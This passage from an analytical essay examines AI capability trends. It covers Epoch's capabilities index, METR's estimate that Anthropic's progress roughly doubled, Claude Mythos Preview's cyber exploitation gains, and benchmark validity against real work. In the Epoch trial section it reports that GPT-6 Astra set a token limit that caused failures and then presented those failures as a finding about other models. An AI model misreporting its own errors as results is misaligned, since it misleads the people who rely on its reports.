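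The acceleration remains under all of these choices, but its apparent cause changes. A bend in April 2024 suggests that something changed before reasoning models appeared, while two lines suggest that reasoning models, or the new training methods that came with them, caused the acceleration.

### The records of November 2026

The 13 reasoning models that set records between September 2024 and June 2026 all scored close to Epoch's trend line. None was more than 1.7 points above it, which is about six weeks of progress, and the lowest was 2.2 points below. GPT-6 Astra's first index value was 166, which seems to have been roughly on trend, since the line rose from about 165 to 168 during September and October. Its 70-point lead on ARC-AGI-3 therefore did not coincide with a break in the index's trend.

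Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, scored higher, at 174. Epoch AI reported that this was above what would be expected from the trend for reasoning models before Astra, but called the score "just one data point".

The size of the surplus is harder to determine because Epoch changed its method five days before the release. The September line gives 167.9 for 9 November. Fable 5.2's score of 174 is 6.1 points higher, or about five months of progress, but the two values come from different versions of the index. Epoch found that the new method changed the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average, but Astra's score rose from 166 to 169. If the new method raised the whole recent frontier by three points, Fable 5.2's surplus would be about three points, or less than three months of progress.

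A safer calculation uses two values from the new version. Fable 5.2 leads Astra by 5 points, but the trend accounts for 1.2 points of that lead for each month between the two releases. Astra was not in Epoch's data on 1 September, so the releases were probably no more than ten weeks apart. The trend would then explain at most 2.7 of the 5 points, and the remainder would equal at least two months of progress at the trend rate. This assumes that Astra was on trend in the new version, and Epoch would need to refit the line to check that.

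Even a surplus of six points would not be decisive on its own. In the September version, Epoch's 90% prediction interval for a record-setting model on 9 November runs from about 164 to 174, so a value of 174 would be at the top of the expected range.

A second model from another developer makes a chance result less likely. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, names the two models as the top two on the index. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 174, which was also above the earlier trend. But both models were scored on the index's benchmarks, so an error in a benchmark's estimated difficulty could raise both scores. The models also appeared within weeks of each other, so their scores are almost no evidence of whether the slope has changed. If the jump lasts, the record should be about 181 in May 2027 at the old pace, or about 188 at twice that pace. If the record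 is still near 174, the November records will look more like GPT-4's.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR had more data to search for a change in slope. Its staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time workers, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the staff held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

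The central measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR concluded that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, but that a speedup nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising.

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 rules out an unchanged pace only if METR's way of analysing the data is right. Other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1, which is almost no acceleration, to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the estimate was 1.4. METR said this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

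Outsiders can check only part of the case. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and indicate what kinds of evidence were missing. According to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to combine. Readers can't tell how strongly, if at all, the redacted evidence supports the estimate.

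### A faster pace, a jump or a late arrival?

Part of the apparent change in slope could be a jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the results for public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview with no other change in pace. He argues that METR's data on unreleased models rule this out, because those models continue to move further from the old trend line.

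dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart to allow for both a jump and a new slope. The data matched a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. The ratio was 1.69 if the steeper slope began ten weeks later, to give researchers time to benefit from the new model. When a fit has no term for a jump, some of the jump ends up in the slope, which may be why these ratios are lower than METR's 1.9. dprkay also warns that the error bars are large enough for the whole pattern to be noise that happens to match what people expected.

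nostalgebraist raises a different objection in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread begun in 2024. In a comment posted after METR's report, nostalgebraist argues that the acceleration of 2024 was mainly OpenAI's, and that Anthropic's models showed no such break until late 2025, when their pace also roughly doubled. If each company sped up once by a similar amount, Anthropic's break may have the same cause as OpenAI's a year earlier, which was reinforcement learning on reasoning. AI assistance with research would then not be needed to explain Anthropic's break, and nobody had proposed it as an explanation for OpenAI's.

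Epoch's public values from September give this some support. Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. From then until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it rose by about 22 points a year, 1.7 times as fast. If the second period is extended to mid-August, the ratio falls to 1.4, because Anthropic did not beat its own best score in those two months. With so few models, two months without a new record can change the estimate as much as a different method can.

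The same values also raise a difficulty for nostalgebraist's explanation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first Anthropic model that Epoch classes as a reasoning model, came out in February 2025. It scored 7.5 points above Anthropic's best model from four months earlier, but progress over the next seven months was slow, about 9 points a year. Reasoning training therefore seems to have given Anthropic a jump first, and the steeper slope came more than half a year later. A later increase in the scale of that training or growing help from AI could explain the delay.

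METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and calls this substantially uncertain. It thinks other factors probably influenced the start of the acceleration in late 2025. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below half. He argues that a company whose researchers become faster has good reason to buy them more computing power for experiments, and that this extra computing power deserves part of the credit. In the model he uses, the pace of software progress is proportional to

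$$(\text{research labour})^{0.55}\times(\text{research compute})^{0.45}.$$

If labour and the compute that researchers use to test ideas both triple, progress becomes three times as fast. Tripling labour alone would make it only 1.8 times as fast. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but Tadepalli's argument is about the compute used to test ideas.

Anthropic's policy threshold for dramatically accelerated progress depends on the cause of the progress as well as its pace. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from METR's report that Anthropic has already crossed it. She works at METR but did not contribute to the report or see the redacted evidence. Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR's companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*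 (2026), agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, and also finds it plausible that those models had already crossed their early warning threshold.

Results from later models should help distinguish between the explanations. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that time horizons have been growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and expects the pace to slow in 2026 or 2027, because developers can increase reinforcement learning's share of their computing budgets quickly only while that share is small. If the growing share caused the steeper slope, progress should slow as the share levels off. But if AI research assistance is the main cause, the slope should stay steep or become steeper as models improve.

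## Was Claude Mythos Preview a step change?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access to organisations that maintain important software so that they could find and fix flaws in their code. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) calls the model "a step-change in vulnerability discovery and exploitation". Discovery means finding a flaw in a program, and exploitation means turning a known flaw into a working attack. Anthropic also reported, on different evidence, that the model's general capability was above the company's earlier trend.

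### Anthropic's index and slope ratio

Anthropic measured general capability with AECI, its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It fitted the index to about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Only a few models and benchmarks link the internal scores to the public ones, so AECI values aren't comparable with Epoch's. Outsiders can't check Anthropic's numbers, although they can use the same method.

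To look for acceleration, Anthropic took each model's best setting and left out models that did not set a company record. It then fitted one straight line to the models before a chosen breakpoint and another to those after it. The slope ratio (the later slope divided by the earlier one) ranged from 1.86 to 4.3 across the three breakpoints Anthropic tried.

The breakpoint matters so much because the later line is fitted to very few data points. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, which came out 134 days before Mythos Preview, the slope rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8. With the break at Opus 4.6, which came out 61 days before, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4.

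A single jump can produce such a spread without any change in the underlying pace. Suppose the old line rises $b$ points a year, and a new model lands $J$ points above it at the end of a segment that lasts $T$ years. The slope ratio is then about

$$1+\frac{J}{bT}.$$

Anthropic later put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above a trend line that rises 13.6 points a year. A jump of that size gives a ratio of 2.2 when measured over 134 days and 3.6 over 61 days. The reported ratios are therefore evidence that this one model was unusually strong, but not that its successors would improve faster.

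### How precisely the index could place the model

Most of the benchmarks in the fit were too easy to place Mythos Preview precisely, so Anthropic reported wide error bars. It calculated them by refitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks. This method shows how much the result depends on particular benchmarks, but it can't detect a bias in the whole collection. Anthropic named the choice of benchmarks as its greatest uncertainty.

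Anthropic also removed whole families of benchmarks and groups of models to see whether the slope ratio changed. It described the ratio as relatively stable, but wrote in its conclusion that the size of the bend varied significantly across the changes it tried, so the direction of the bend is better supported than its size.

In another check, Anthropic refitted the index for each past release date, using only the scores available at the time. If every earlier model had also looked like a break on its release day, Mythos Preview's surplus would mean little. Anthropic explains the purpose of this check but gives no figures for it.

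### Why Anthropic did not credit AI

Under Anthropic's safety policy, faster progress matters most if AI is doing the research that causes it. Anthropic concluded that this had not happened, and gave four reasons.

Anthropic's most direct argument was that it could trace the gains it had identified to advances by human researchers. The people involved said in interviews that the AI models of the time had not helped them significantly. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic kept the details confidential, although it shared more with external reviewers.

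Anthropic also pointed out that any AI help in building Mythos Preview came from earlier models, so the bend in the index isn't evidence of what Mythos Preview itself contributes to research. Staff had made several early claims that the model had delivered a major research contribution. When Anthropic followed them up, it found that the contributions were real but smaller than they had seemed, and that in some cases the model had reliably carried out a person's idea. Anthropic investigated mainly positive claims, so it may have missed contributions that nobody had noticed.

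The last reason is Anthropic's calculation that the productivity gain from Mythos Preview would make overall progress less than twice as fast, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Technical staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Doubling the speed of progress would take a productivity gain about ten times larger.

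That estimate implies that progress scales with productivity to the power of only about 0.19. Tadepalli later analysed Anthropic's acceleration using a model with an exponent of 0.55 for research labour. In that model, quadrupling labour alone would make progress 2.1 times as fast. Staff probably overestimate how much their gains on individual tasks add to useful research, but the calculation is still the weakest of the four reasons. Anthropic was less confident in its overall conclusion than it had been for any earlier AI model.

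### What the next Claude models showed

Claude Opus 4.7 came out nine days after the announcement. Anthropic fitted a line to its eight record-setting models up to Opus 4.6 and found that Opus 4.7 was about 1.0 point above the line and Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it. At 13.6 points a year, Opus 4.7 was about four weeks ahead of the line and Mythos Preview about five months ahead.

*Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a commentary on that model's system card, takes this as a sign that Mythos Preview was above trend because it is a larger model. That would explain why the later Opus models were not above trend as well. Opus 4.8, released in late May, was also on the earlier trend.

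In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reported results for Mythos 5, the first direct successor to Mythos Preview. Mythos 5 scored 161.3 on AECI, with a 95% interval from 157.3 to 165.4. In the same fit, the best version of Mythos Preview scored 158.9, with an interval from 156.2 to 162.8. The gain of 2.4 points in nine weeks is equivalent to 13.8 points a year, almost exactly the old pace. At twice the old pace, the gain would have been 4.7 points.

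Anthropic concluded that its models were still following the old trend line, shifted up by the Mythos Preview jump. But results from only two models, with such wide intervals, can't rule out a faster pace. METR, which had data on later unreleased models, found in October that the slope had also steepened.

### Comparison with other developers

A five-month jump in Anthropic's own series doesn't necessarily move the frontier by five months, because a company that is behind can jump by catching up. Opus 4.6 was about two points below the public trend line in February, according to values Epoch AI published in September, so part of Mythos Preview's gain only brought Anthropic level with its competitors.

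Epoch's September table has no value for Mythos Preview, but *How good is Mythos?*, an analysis from May 2026, estimates one by running Epoch's published code on the benchmark scores in Anthropic's system card. The result was about 160.4, or one month ahead of the trend, with an uncertainty range from one month behind to 3.7 months ahead. A different choice of benchmarks gave 161.5, or two months ahead.

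Claude Fable 5, the public configuration of Mythos 5, allows a more direct comparison. It scored 162.5 on Epoch AI's index in June, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had scored 161.7 in April, with an interval from 159.0 to 164.9. Fable 5 scored 0.8 points higher than GPT-5.5 Pro, less than the 1.8 points the trend would have added between the two release dates. Fable 5 was about two weeks ahead of the trend line on release, while GPT-5.5 Pro had been almost six weeks ahead. Safety filters may have lowered some of Fable 5's scores, but the comparison shows no sign of a general step change.

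Individual benchmark scores could make Mythos Preview look much further ahead. On Humanity's Last Exam without web search, it scored 56.8%, up from the previous record of 46.4%. That gain meets the ten-point rule, but *How good is Mythos?* puts the model only about five weeks ahead of trend on this test, because scores had been rising so quickly.

The analysis puts the model ten months ahead on SWE-bench Verified, where it scored 93.9%. That score is suspicious because the model failed only about 30 tasks, so it must have passed at least 51 of the 82 that OpenAI's audit had found seriously faulty. Anthropic said that memorization was not a primary explanation for the model's improvement on SWE-bench tests, relying on an AI judge's estimate of the chance that each solution was memorized.

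The same judge gave a median chance of 42% for SWE-Bench Pro and 35% for SWE-bench Verified, even though Pro's designers chose its tasks to reduce contamination. Either the judge is unreliable or the model had seen more of SWE-Bench Pro than expected. Leaving out SWE-Bench Pro lowers the general capability estimate of 161.5 by 0.9 points.

A measurement fault can also hide a gain. In one of Anthropic's tests of AI research skill, the model tries to make a small language model train faster, and its score is the speedup. Anthropic discovered that earlier runs had used different processors, so it repeated them all on one type. Mythos Preview's speedup rose from 42 times to 61 times, while Opus 4.6's stayed at about 30 times, and Mythos Preview's lead grew from 41% to 98%. However, Opus 4.7 reached 51 times while staying on the general trend line, so most of the gain over Opus 4.6 wasn't unique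 to Mythos Preview.

### Why the cyber gap was hard to see

The first independent results also suggested ordinary progress in cybersecurity. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tested an early checkpoint, a version of the model saved before training was complete. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. In May, *How good is Mythos?* combined the published cyber results and put Mythos Preview less than a month ahead of trend. GPT-5.5 was 1.4 months ahead.

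A month later, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gave a very different estimate. Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of exploitation, into a cyber version of its capabilities index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months). GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (interval: 1 to 5 months).

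The estimates differ partly because they are based on different checkpoints of the model. In AISI's first tests, the early checkpoint completed a simulated attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. AISI then tested a newer checkpoint, which succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. It was also the first model to complete a simulation of an industrial control system, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Microsoft's test of defensive skills also used the early checkpoint, which scored almost exactly what the trend predicted.

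AISI's later report gives GPT-5.5 a success rate of 3 in 10 on the company network, but ten attempts are very few. If two models each had a 45% chance of success, their results in ten attempts each would differ by three or more successes about one time in four. The industrial simulation is also uncertain evidence, because early checkpoints of Mythos 5 failed to complete it. These tests show how much a comparison can depend on the checkpoint, but they can't establish a seven-month lead.

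Saturated benchmarks hid more of the gap. Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at the 35 challenges that Anthropic ran from Cybench, an older set of hacking exercises, so it could not have scored any higher. The May analysis also used the median across benchmarks, so a few very large gains on harder tests would have had little effect on its estimate.

The two analyses disagree most sharply about CyberGym, the test on which Anthropic later revised Opus 4.6's score. *How good is Mythos?* treats the CyberGym result as the strongest evidence against a large jump, because Mythos Preview scored 83.1%, close to the trend and to GPT-5.5's 81.8%. Epoch AI suspects that the test is essentially saturated. A model earns credit only for reproducing the flaw described in the task, and Epoch thinks the prompt doesn't make this clear enough. Mythos Preview made the software crash in 97.1% of tasks,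 so in many of the tasks it failed, it may have triggered a different flaw. If so, CyberGym is a poor test of whether the model was far ahead.

New benchmarks, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym, left more room for scores to rise. The next table uses Anthropic's scores to compare Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.8, which came out seven weeks later.

| Test | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
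|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: reproducing a described flaw | 83.1% | 78.1% | 5.0 | 0.32 |
| OSS-Fuzz: finding a flaw that causes a crash, without hints | 76.7% | 61.5% | 15.2 | 0.72 |
| ExploitBench: average progress towards a working exploit | 69% | 40% | 29 | 1.21 |
| Firefox 147: completing an exploit | 70.8% | 8.8% | 62.0 | 3.22 |

The gap is widest on the tests of exploitation, whether measured in points or log-odds. The Firefox result overstates the gap, because the table counts only complete exploits and Opus 4.8 often got part of the way. The gap is smaller but still large on ExploitBench, which gives partial credit.

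The Firefox test is also narrower than its 250 attempts make it seem. Anthropic found that almost every successful run by Mythos Preview relied on the same two flaws. When Anthropic removed those flaws and repeated the test, Mythos Preview still outperformed the older Claude models.

Epoch's estimate also has weaknesses. Some of the scores come from developers, and Epoch had to estimate the highest attainable score on some tests. For example, it capped ExploitGym at 65% because the ExploitGym paper estimates that only 60–70% of the flaws can be exploited in the required way. Any cap of 50% or more gave similar results. Cybersecurity also attracted attention because its gains looked unusually large, so selection probably inflates the surplus somewhat. But even the bottom of the interval is three months ahead of trend.

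### Evidence from disclosed flaws

Benchmarks were less informative about discovery, because no public test of finding flaws in source code was still hard enough to distinguish the leading models. Epoch AI therefore counted the serious flaws disclosed by 21 notable organisations. Just as Mythos Preview became available, the count rose to 2.4 times its 2025 average in April and 3.6 times in May.

But spending on the search for flaws rose at the same time. Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using Anthropic's models, and OpenAI had its own programme. If an organisation spends three times as much on searching and finds three times as many flaws, its tools needn't have improved. Epoch's count can't separate the effect of higher spending from that of better tools, because nobody measured how many flaws the same organisations would have found with an older model and the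 same budget.

Earlier models were already good at finding software flaws. AISLE, a security startup, says that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had presented as examples of Mythos Preview's work. Recognising a flaw in a selected piece of code is easier than finding it in a large project, so AISLE's result doesn't show that the small models would have found the flaws on their own.

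The result on curl, a widely used program for transferring data, is better evidence. Its maintainers had reportedly already searched the code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. However, curl is among the most heavily checked programs in the world, so there may have been little left for even a much better tool to find.

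Reports from other users are more favourable. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, judged the model as good as elite security researchers, although it did not find entirely new kinds of flaw. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found that it raised few false alarms. Epoch thinks this is partly because the model is good at writing exploits, and a working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real. Fewer false alarms save reviewers time, which can make a model much more useful even if it doesn't find many more flaws than its predecessors.

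### Which abilities took a step?

Sceptics were right to reject the broadest claims about the model. *How good is Mythos?* quotes a claim that the model could break into almost any computer on Earth. AISI concluded, much more narrowly, that it could attack small company networks with weak security once it had access to them. Its simulations had no active defenders and did not penalise the model for setting off alarms.

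The sceptics' case is also strong for general capability. The five-month jump is real within Anthropic's own series, but estimates against the whole field put the model only one or two months ahead, and the lower estimate is compatible with no lead. Even that lead depends on dating Mythos Preview from its announcement, when other models are dated from when the public could use them. By the time the public gained access to its successor in June, the trend had almost caught up.

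For exploitation, the evidence favours a step change. Even Epoch's lower limit of three months is a clear break, and the gap between Anthropic's model lines has lasted. Claude Fable 5.1 was only about two points ahead of Claude Opus 5 on Epoch's general index, yet Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1, its counterpart for approved users, substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all cyber tests. The lead in exploitation is much larger than one would expect from the difference in general capability. However, that lead is for a given number of tokens, and GPT-5.5 cost about a fifth to a quarter as much per token, so an attacker or defender with a fixed budget might have seen a smaller difference.

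A step change in discovering software flaws is possible but unproven. Mythos Preview clearly outperformed Opus 4.8 on OSS-Fuzz, but the benchmark has too few earlier scores to calculate a trend. Evaluators could get better evidence by giving Mythos Preview and several older models the same code and budget, then counting the confirmed flaws and false alarms from each.

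## Does a jump in scores show up in real work?

A gain can be too large to be due to chance, appear on many benchmarks and still make little difference to anyone's work. Benchmarks stand in for the tasks that people care about, so how informative a gain is depends on the tests' construct validity, which is how well they measure the abilities they are meant to measure. Psychologists developed the concept for traits such as personality, which nobody can observe directly.

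### Why agreement among benchmarks is not enough

Researchers often assess construct validity by comparing tests with one another. Kearns explains that scores on tests of the same ability should agree (convergent validity), and should agree less with scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). Epoch AI's correlations between benchmarks fit the first requirement better than the second, because benchmarks in the same category were only slightly more correlated than benchmarks in different categories.

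Even a perfect pattern would leave a problem, because benchmarks can share a format as well as a skill. Many consist of short tasks that come with all the necessary information and have answers a program can check. Suppose a new model gains $u$ points on every benchmark because it is better at the skill, and another $v$ points because it is better at tasks in this format. Its gain on benchmark $i$ is

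$$g_i=u+v+e_i,$$

where $e_i$ is chance error. Averaging over more benchmarks shrinks the error, but the average settles at $u+v$. If $u$ is 3 and $v$ is 8, a hundred benchmarks will together show a gain of 11 points, while work in a different format improves by only 3.

Benchmarks built from professional tasks reduce this problem but don't remove it. In a February 2026 report, summarised on Epoch AI's *Publications* page, Brand and Burnham expect progress on such benchmarks to correlate with economic usefulness, but they find the tasks too self-contained to indicate full automation.

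### A review of 445 benchmarks

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examines how carefully researchers connect their benchmarks to the abilities they claim to test. The review began with 46,114 articles published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and screening with a language model left 522. A team of 29 experts then kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially modified benchmark, and answered 21 questions about each.

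| What the benchmark's creators did | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Defined the ability they claimed to test | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence for construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

The reviewers judged 47.8% of the definitions contested. Researchers disagree, for example, about what "harmlessness" means. Therefore, only about 41% of all the benchmarks had a widely agreed definition.

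The choice of tasks can also limit what a score means. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without a calculator. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score doesn't predict how well it would do with larger numbers.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Benchmark creators should define the ability precisely, prevent unrelated skills from affecting the score, and choose tasks that represent the whole range they want to cover. They should explain the limitations of any data they reuse, check for contamination, and use statistical methods to compare models. They should also analyse the models' errors and justify the claim that the test measures the ability. Error analysis is especially useful for interpreting a jump. If an old model failed a reasoning test mainly because it formatted its answers incorrectly,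 a new model could gain many points without reasoning any better.

Most articles in the review had one main reviewer, and in a sample of 46 that the team reviewed twice, agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, which are common in launch tables. Poor documentation doesn't prove that a benchmark is a bad guide to work, and finding out whether it is requires comparing scores with work.

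### Would a maintainer merge the code?

Open-source software is a convenient place to compare benchmark scores with real work, because each project already has maintainers who decide whether code is good enough. A contributor submits a patch, which is a proposed change, and a maintainer either merges it or asks for revisions. SWE-bench Verified uses automated tests instead of a maintainer's judgement.

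METR (2026) recruited four maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects to review 296 patches that five AI models had written for 95 tasks. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of the patches, 265 had passed the automated tests, and METR included the other 31 to check whether the tests had rejected good work. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

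Maintainers can disagree about quality, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a rate of 34% would score 50%.

After this adjustment, the share of tasks with a patch that maintainers would merge was still 24.2 points below the automated score on average (standard error 2.7), compared with 34.9 points without it. The margins of error don't include the uncertainty in the 68% baseline, which is based on only 47 patches and could plausibly be as low as 54%. A 54% baseline would still leave a gap of about 17 points.

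Maintainers rejected some patches for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions. Others passed the tests but broke unrelated code or failed to fix the original problem. METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of better work. The models had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their patches after a review. Better prompts might also have fixed many of the problems.

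The study also includes a jump in score that had little effect on acceptance. Claude Opus 4 passed the automated tests on nine more of the 95 tasks than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a gain of 9.5 points. But the share that maintainers would merge hardly rose, because many of the additional passes had poor code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed only three more tasks than Opus 4, but its code was better. With only 95 tasks, differences this small could be due to chance, so they illustrate how scores and acceptance can diverge but don't show how often this happens.

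Across all five models, the acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automated score, with a standard error of 5.5, which is not significant by the usual standard. When METR kept only models that had been the best on release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. On tasks from one project, the acceptance rate rose faster than the score. The study is therefore strong evidence that automated scores overstated how much usable code these models wrote, but only weak evidence that they overstated how fast the models improved.

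Automated tests can also reject good code, as OpenAI found in its audits. METR's maintainers checked failed patches from 27 tasks and found a good patch for only one task. With so few tasks, the true share of tasks with a good patch among the failures could be as high as 18%.

### FrontierCode

Paying maintainers to review every new model's patches would be expensive. In June 2026, the coding company Cognition launched FrontierCode, a benchmark that applies the maintainers' standard more cheaply. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) argues that models can already write correct code, and that evaluators should now ask whether models can write good code.

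Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page describes a benchmark in which an agent works alone on a real, difficult problem from an open-source project. Hidden tests then check its patch, and a grader applies a rubric that maintainers wrote for the task. The rubric covers whether the code behaves correctly, leaves other features intact, builds cleanly and follows the project's conventions.

Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0 in October. In November, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 49.1% on it, the highest score in Anthropic's comparison. FrontierCode concentrates on hard problems, so a maintainer with a list of ordinary bugs might accept much more than half of the model's patches. The score can't be compared with METR's acceptance rates, which came from different tasks. It also can't show a step change on its own, because a new version of a benchmark has no earlier trend until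 someone runs older models on it.

A rubric is cheaper and more consistent than a panel of maintainers, but it can miss faults that its author didn't foresee. Developers can also train models to satisfy it, as they can with any grader. Epoch AI reviewed FrontierCode 1.1 and found too little information to judge its quality. FrontierCode matches real software work better than a benchmark that uses only tests, but nobody has established how closely its scores follow maintainers' decisions.

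### Epoch's own work as a test

Epoch AI tried a broader comparison with its own staff's work in an October 2026 trial. It gave six models 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and roughly the information a new employee would receive. It made one attempt at each task without human help.

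*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, each satisfying 65% of rubric items. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand over the task. Astra made one of its most serious mistakes in a pilot experiment on other AI models. It set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented those failures as a finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still made a cluttered chart.

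Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task. A partial score of 65% doesn't mean the models could save 65% of the staff's time, because the remaining items may be the hardest and someone has to find the mistakes. The models did best on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, and worst on tasks that needed judgement. This fits the view that benchmark gains depend partly on format.

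Astra and Fable 5.1 tied here, although Epoch AI's Capabilities Index gave Astra 169 and Fable 5.1 166 that month. Eleven tasks are too few to show that the three-point lead had no practical value. Astra already had its 169 that month, before the November switch to the Bayesian method, so the switch can't explain its rise from 166.

Hong and colleagues also removed a task of making basic charts from the trial because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If the task had stayed in with a perfect score and every task counted equally, the leading score would have been about 68%. A benchmark that drops each task once models can do it will understate how much the share of work people can delegate has grown.

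In November, Hong tested six models again, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, although the record on the Capabilities Index had risen by five points since the October trial. The gain may still have had an effect on real work, because a model could go from meeting 65% of the rubric to meeting 95% and still fall short of the standard.

### When a large gain changes little and a small one changes a lot

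A better model may speed up only part of a job. If that part takes up a fraction $f$ of the working time and becomes $s$ times as fast, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/s}.$$

If a developer spends 30% of the day writing code and the rest on meetings, reviews and deciding what to build, doubling the speed of coding makes the whole job 1.18 times as fast. Making coding ten times as fast raises this to 1.37, and even instant coding would raise it only to 1.43. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) makes a similar point about most jobs, where using a computer is one task among many.

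An experiment by METR in early 2025 found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers slower, even though the best models of the time could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own. METR suggests that the gap between automated scores and maintainers' standards makes this result slightly less surprising. Developers save little time on a patch that passes the tests if they then have to rewrite it.

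The opposite can happen when a model becomes reliable enough for people to stop checking its work. Suppose an expense claim takes a person $T=60$ minutes, checking a model's version takes $c=15$ minutes, and the person redoes any claim that is wrong. If the model succeeds with probability $p$, the expected time is $c+(1-p)T$. If the person doesn't check, a correct claim takes none of their time, but each mistake takes $L=600$ minutes to sort out later, so the expected time is $(1-p)L$.

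| Model's success rate | Expected minutes with checking | Expected minutes without checking | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 72 | 570 | The person does it (60 minutes) |
| 20% | 63 | 480 | The person does it (60 minutes) |
| 50% | 45 | 300 | Delegate and check |
| 70% | 33 | 180 | Delegate and check |
| 96% | 17.4 | 24 | Delegate and check |
| 99% | 15.6 | 6 | Delegate without checking |

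In this example, a 15-point gain from 5% to 20% saves no time because the person still does every claim, while a three-point gain from 96% to 99% cuts the time per claim by about two thirds. The numbers are invented, and the example assumes that a check catches every mistake, but the thresholds are realistic. The model crossed one on Epoch's chart-making task when its first attempt became good enough most of the time. On long tasks, small improvements at each step can also combine into a large rise in completed work, as they do in all-or-nothing scoring.

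Price can cancel the benefit of a better score. O’Shei (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* that Fable 5.2 averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per task on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. In the expense example, a model with a 70% success rate saves 27 minutes, worth $27 to a firm that pays $60 an hour. If the model cost $26.54 per claim, the firm would save only 46 cents per claim. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) also argue in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that many tasks can't justify the cost of Fable 5.2. Their benchmark's 206 professional tasks cover fields such as chip design and finance, where they expect frontier models to matter most, so a higher score may mean little for an ordinary office.

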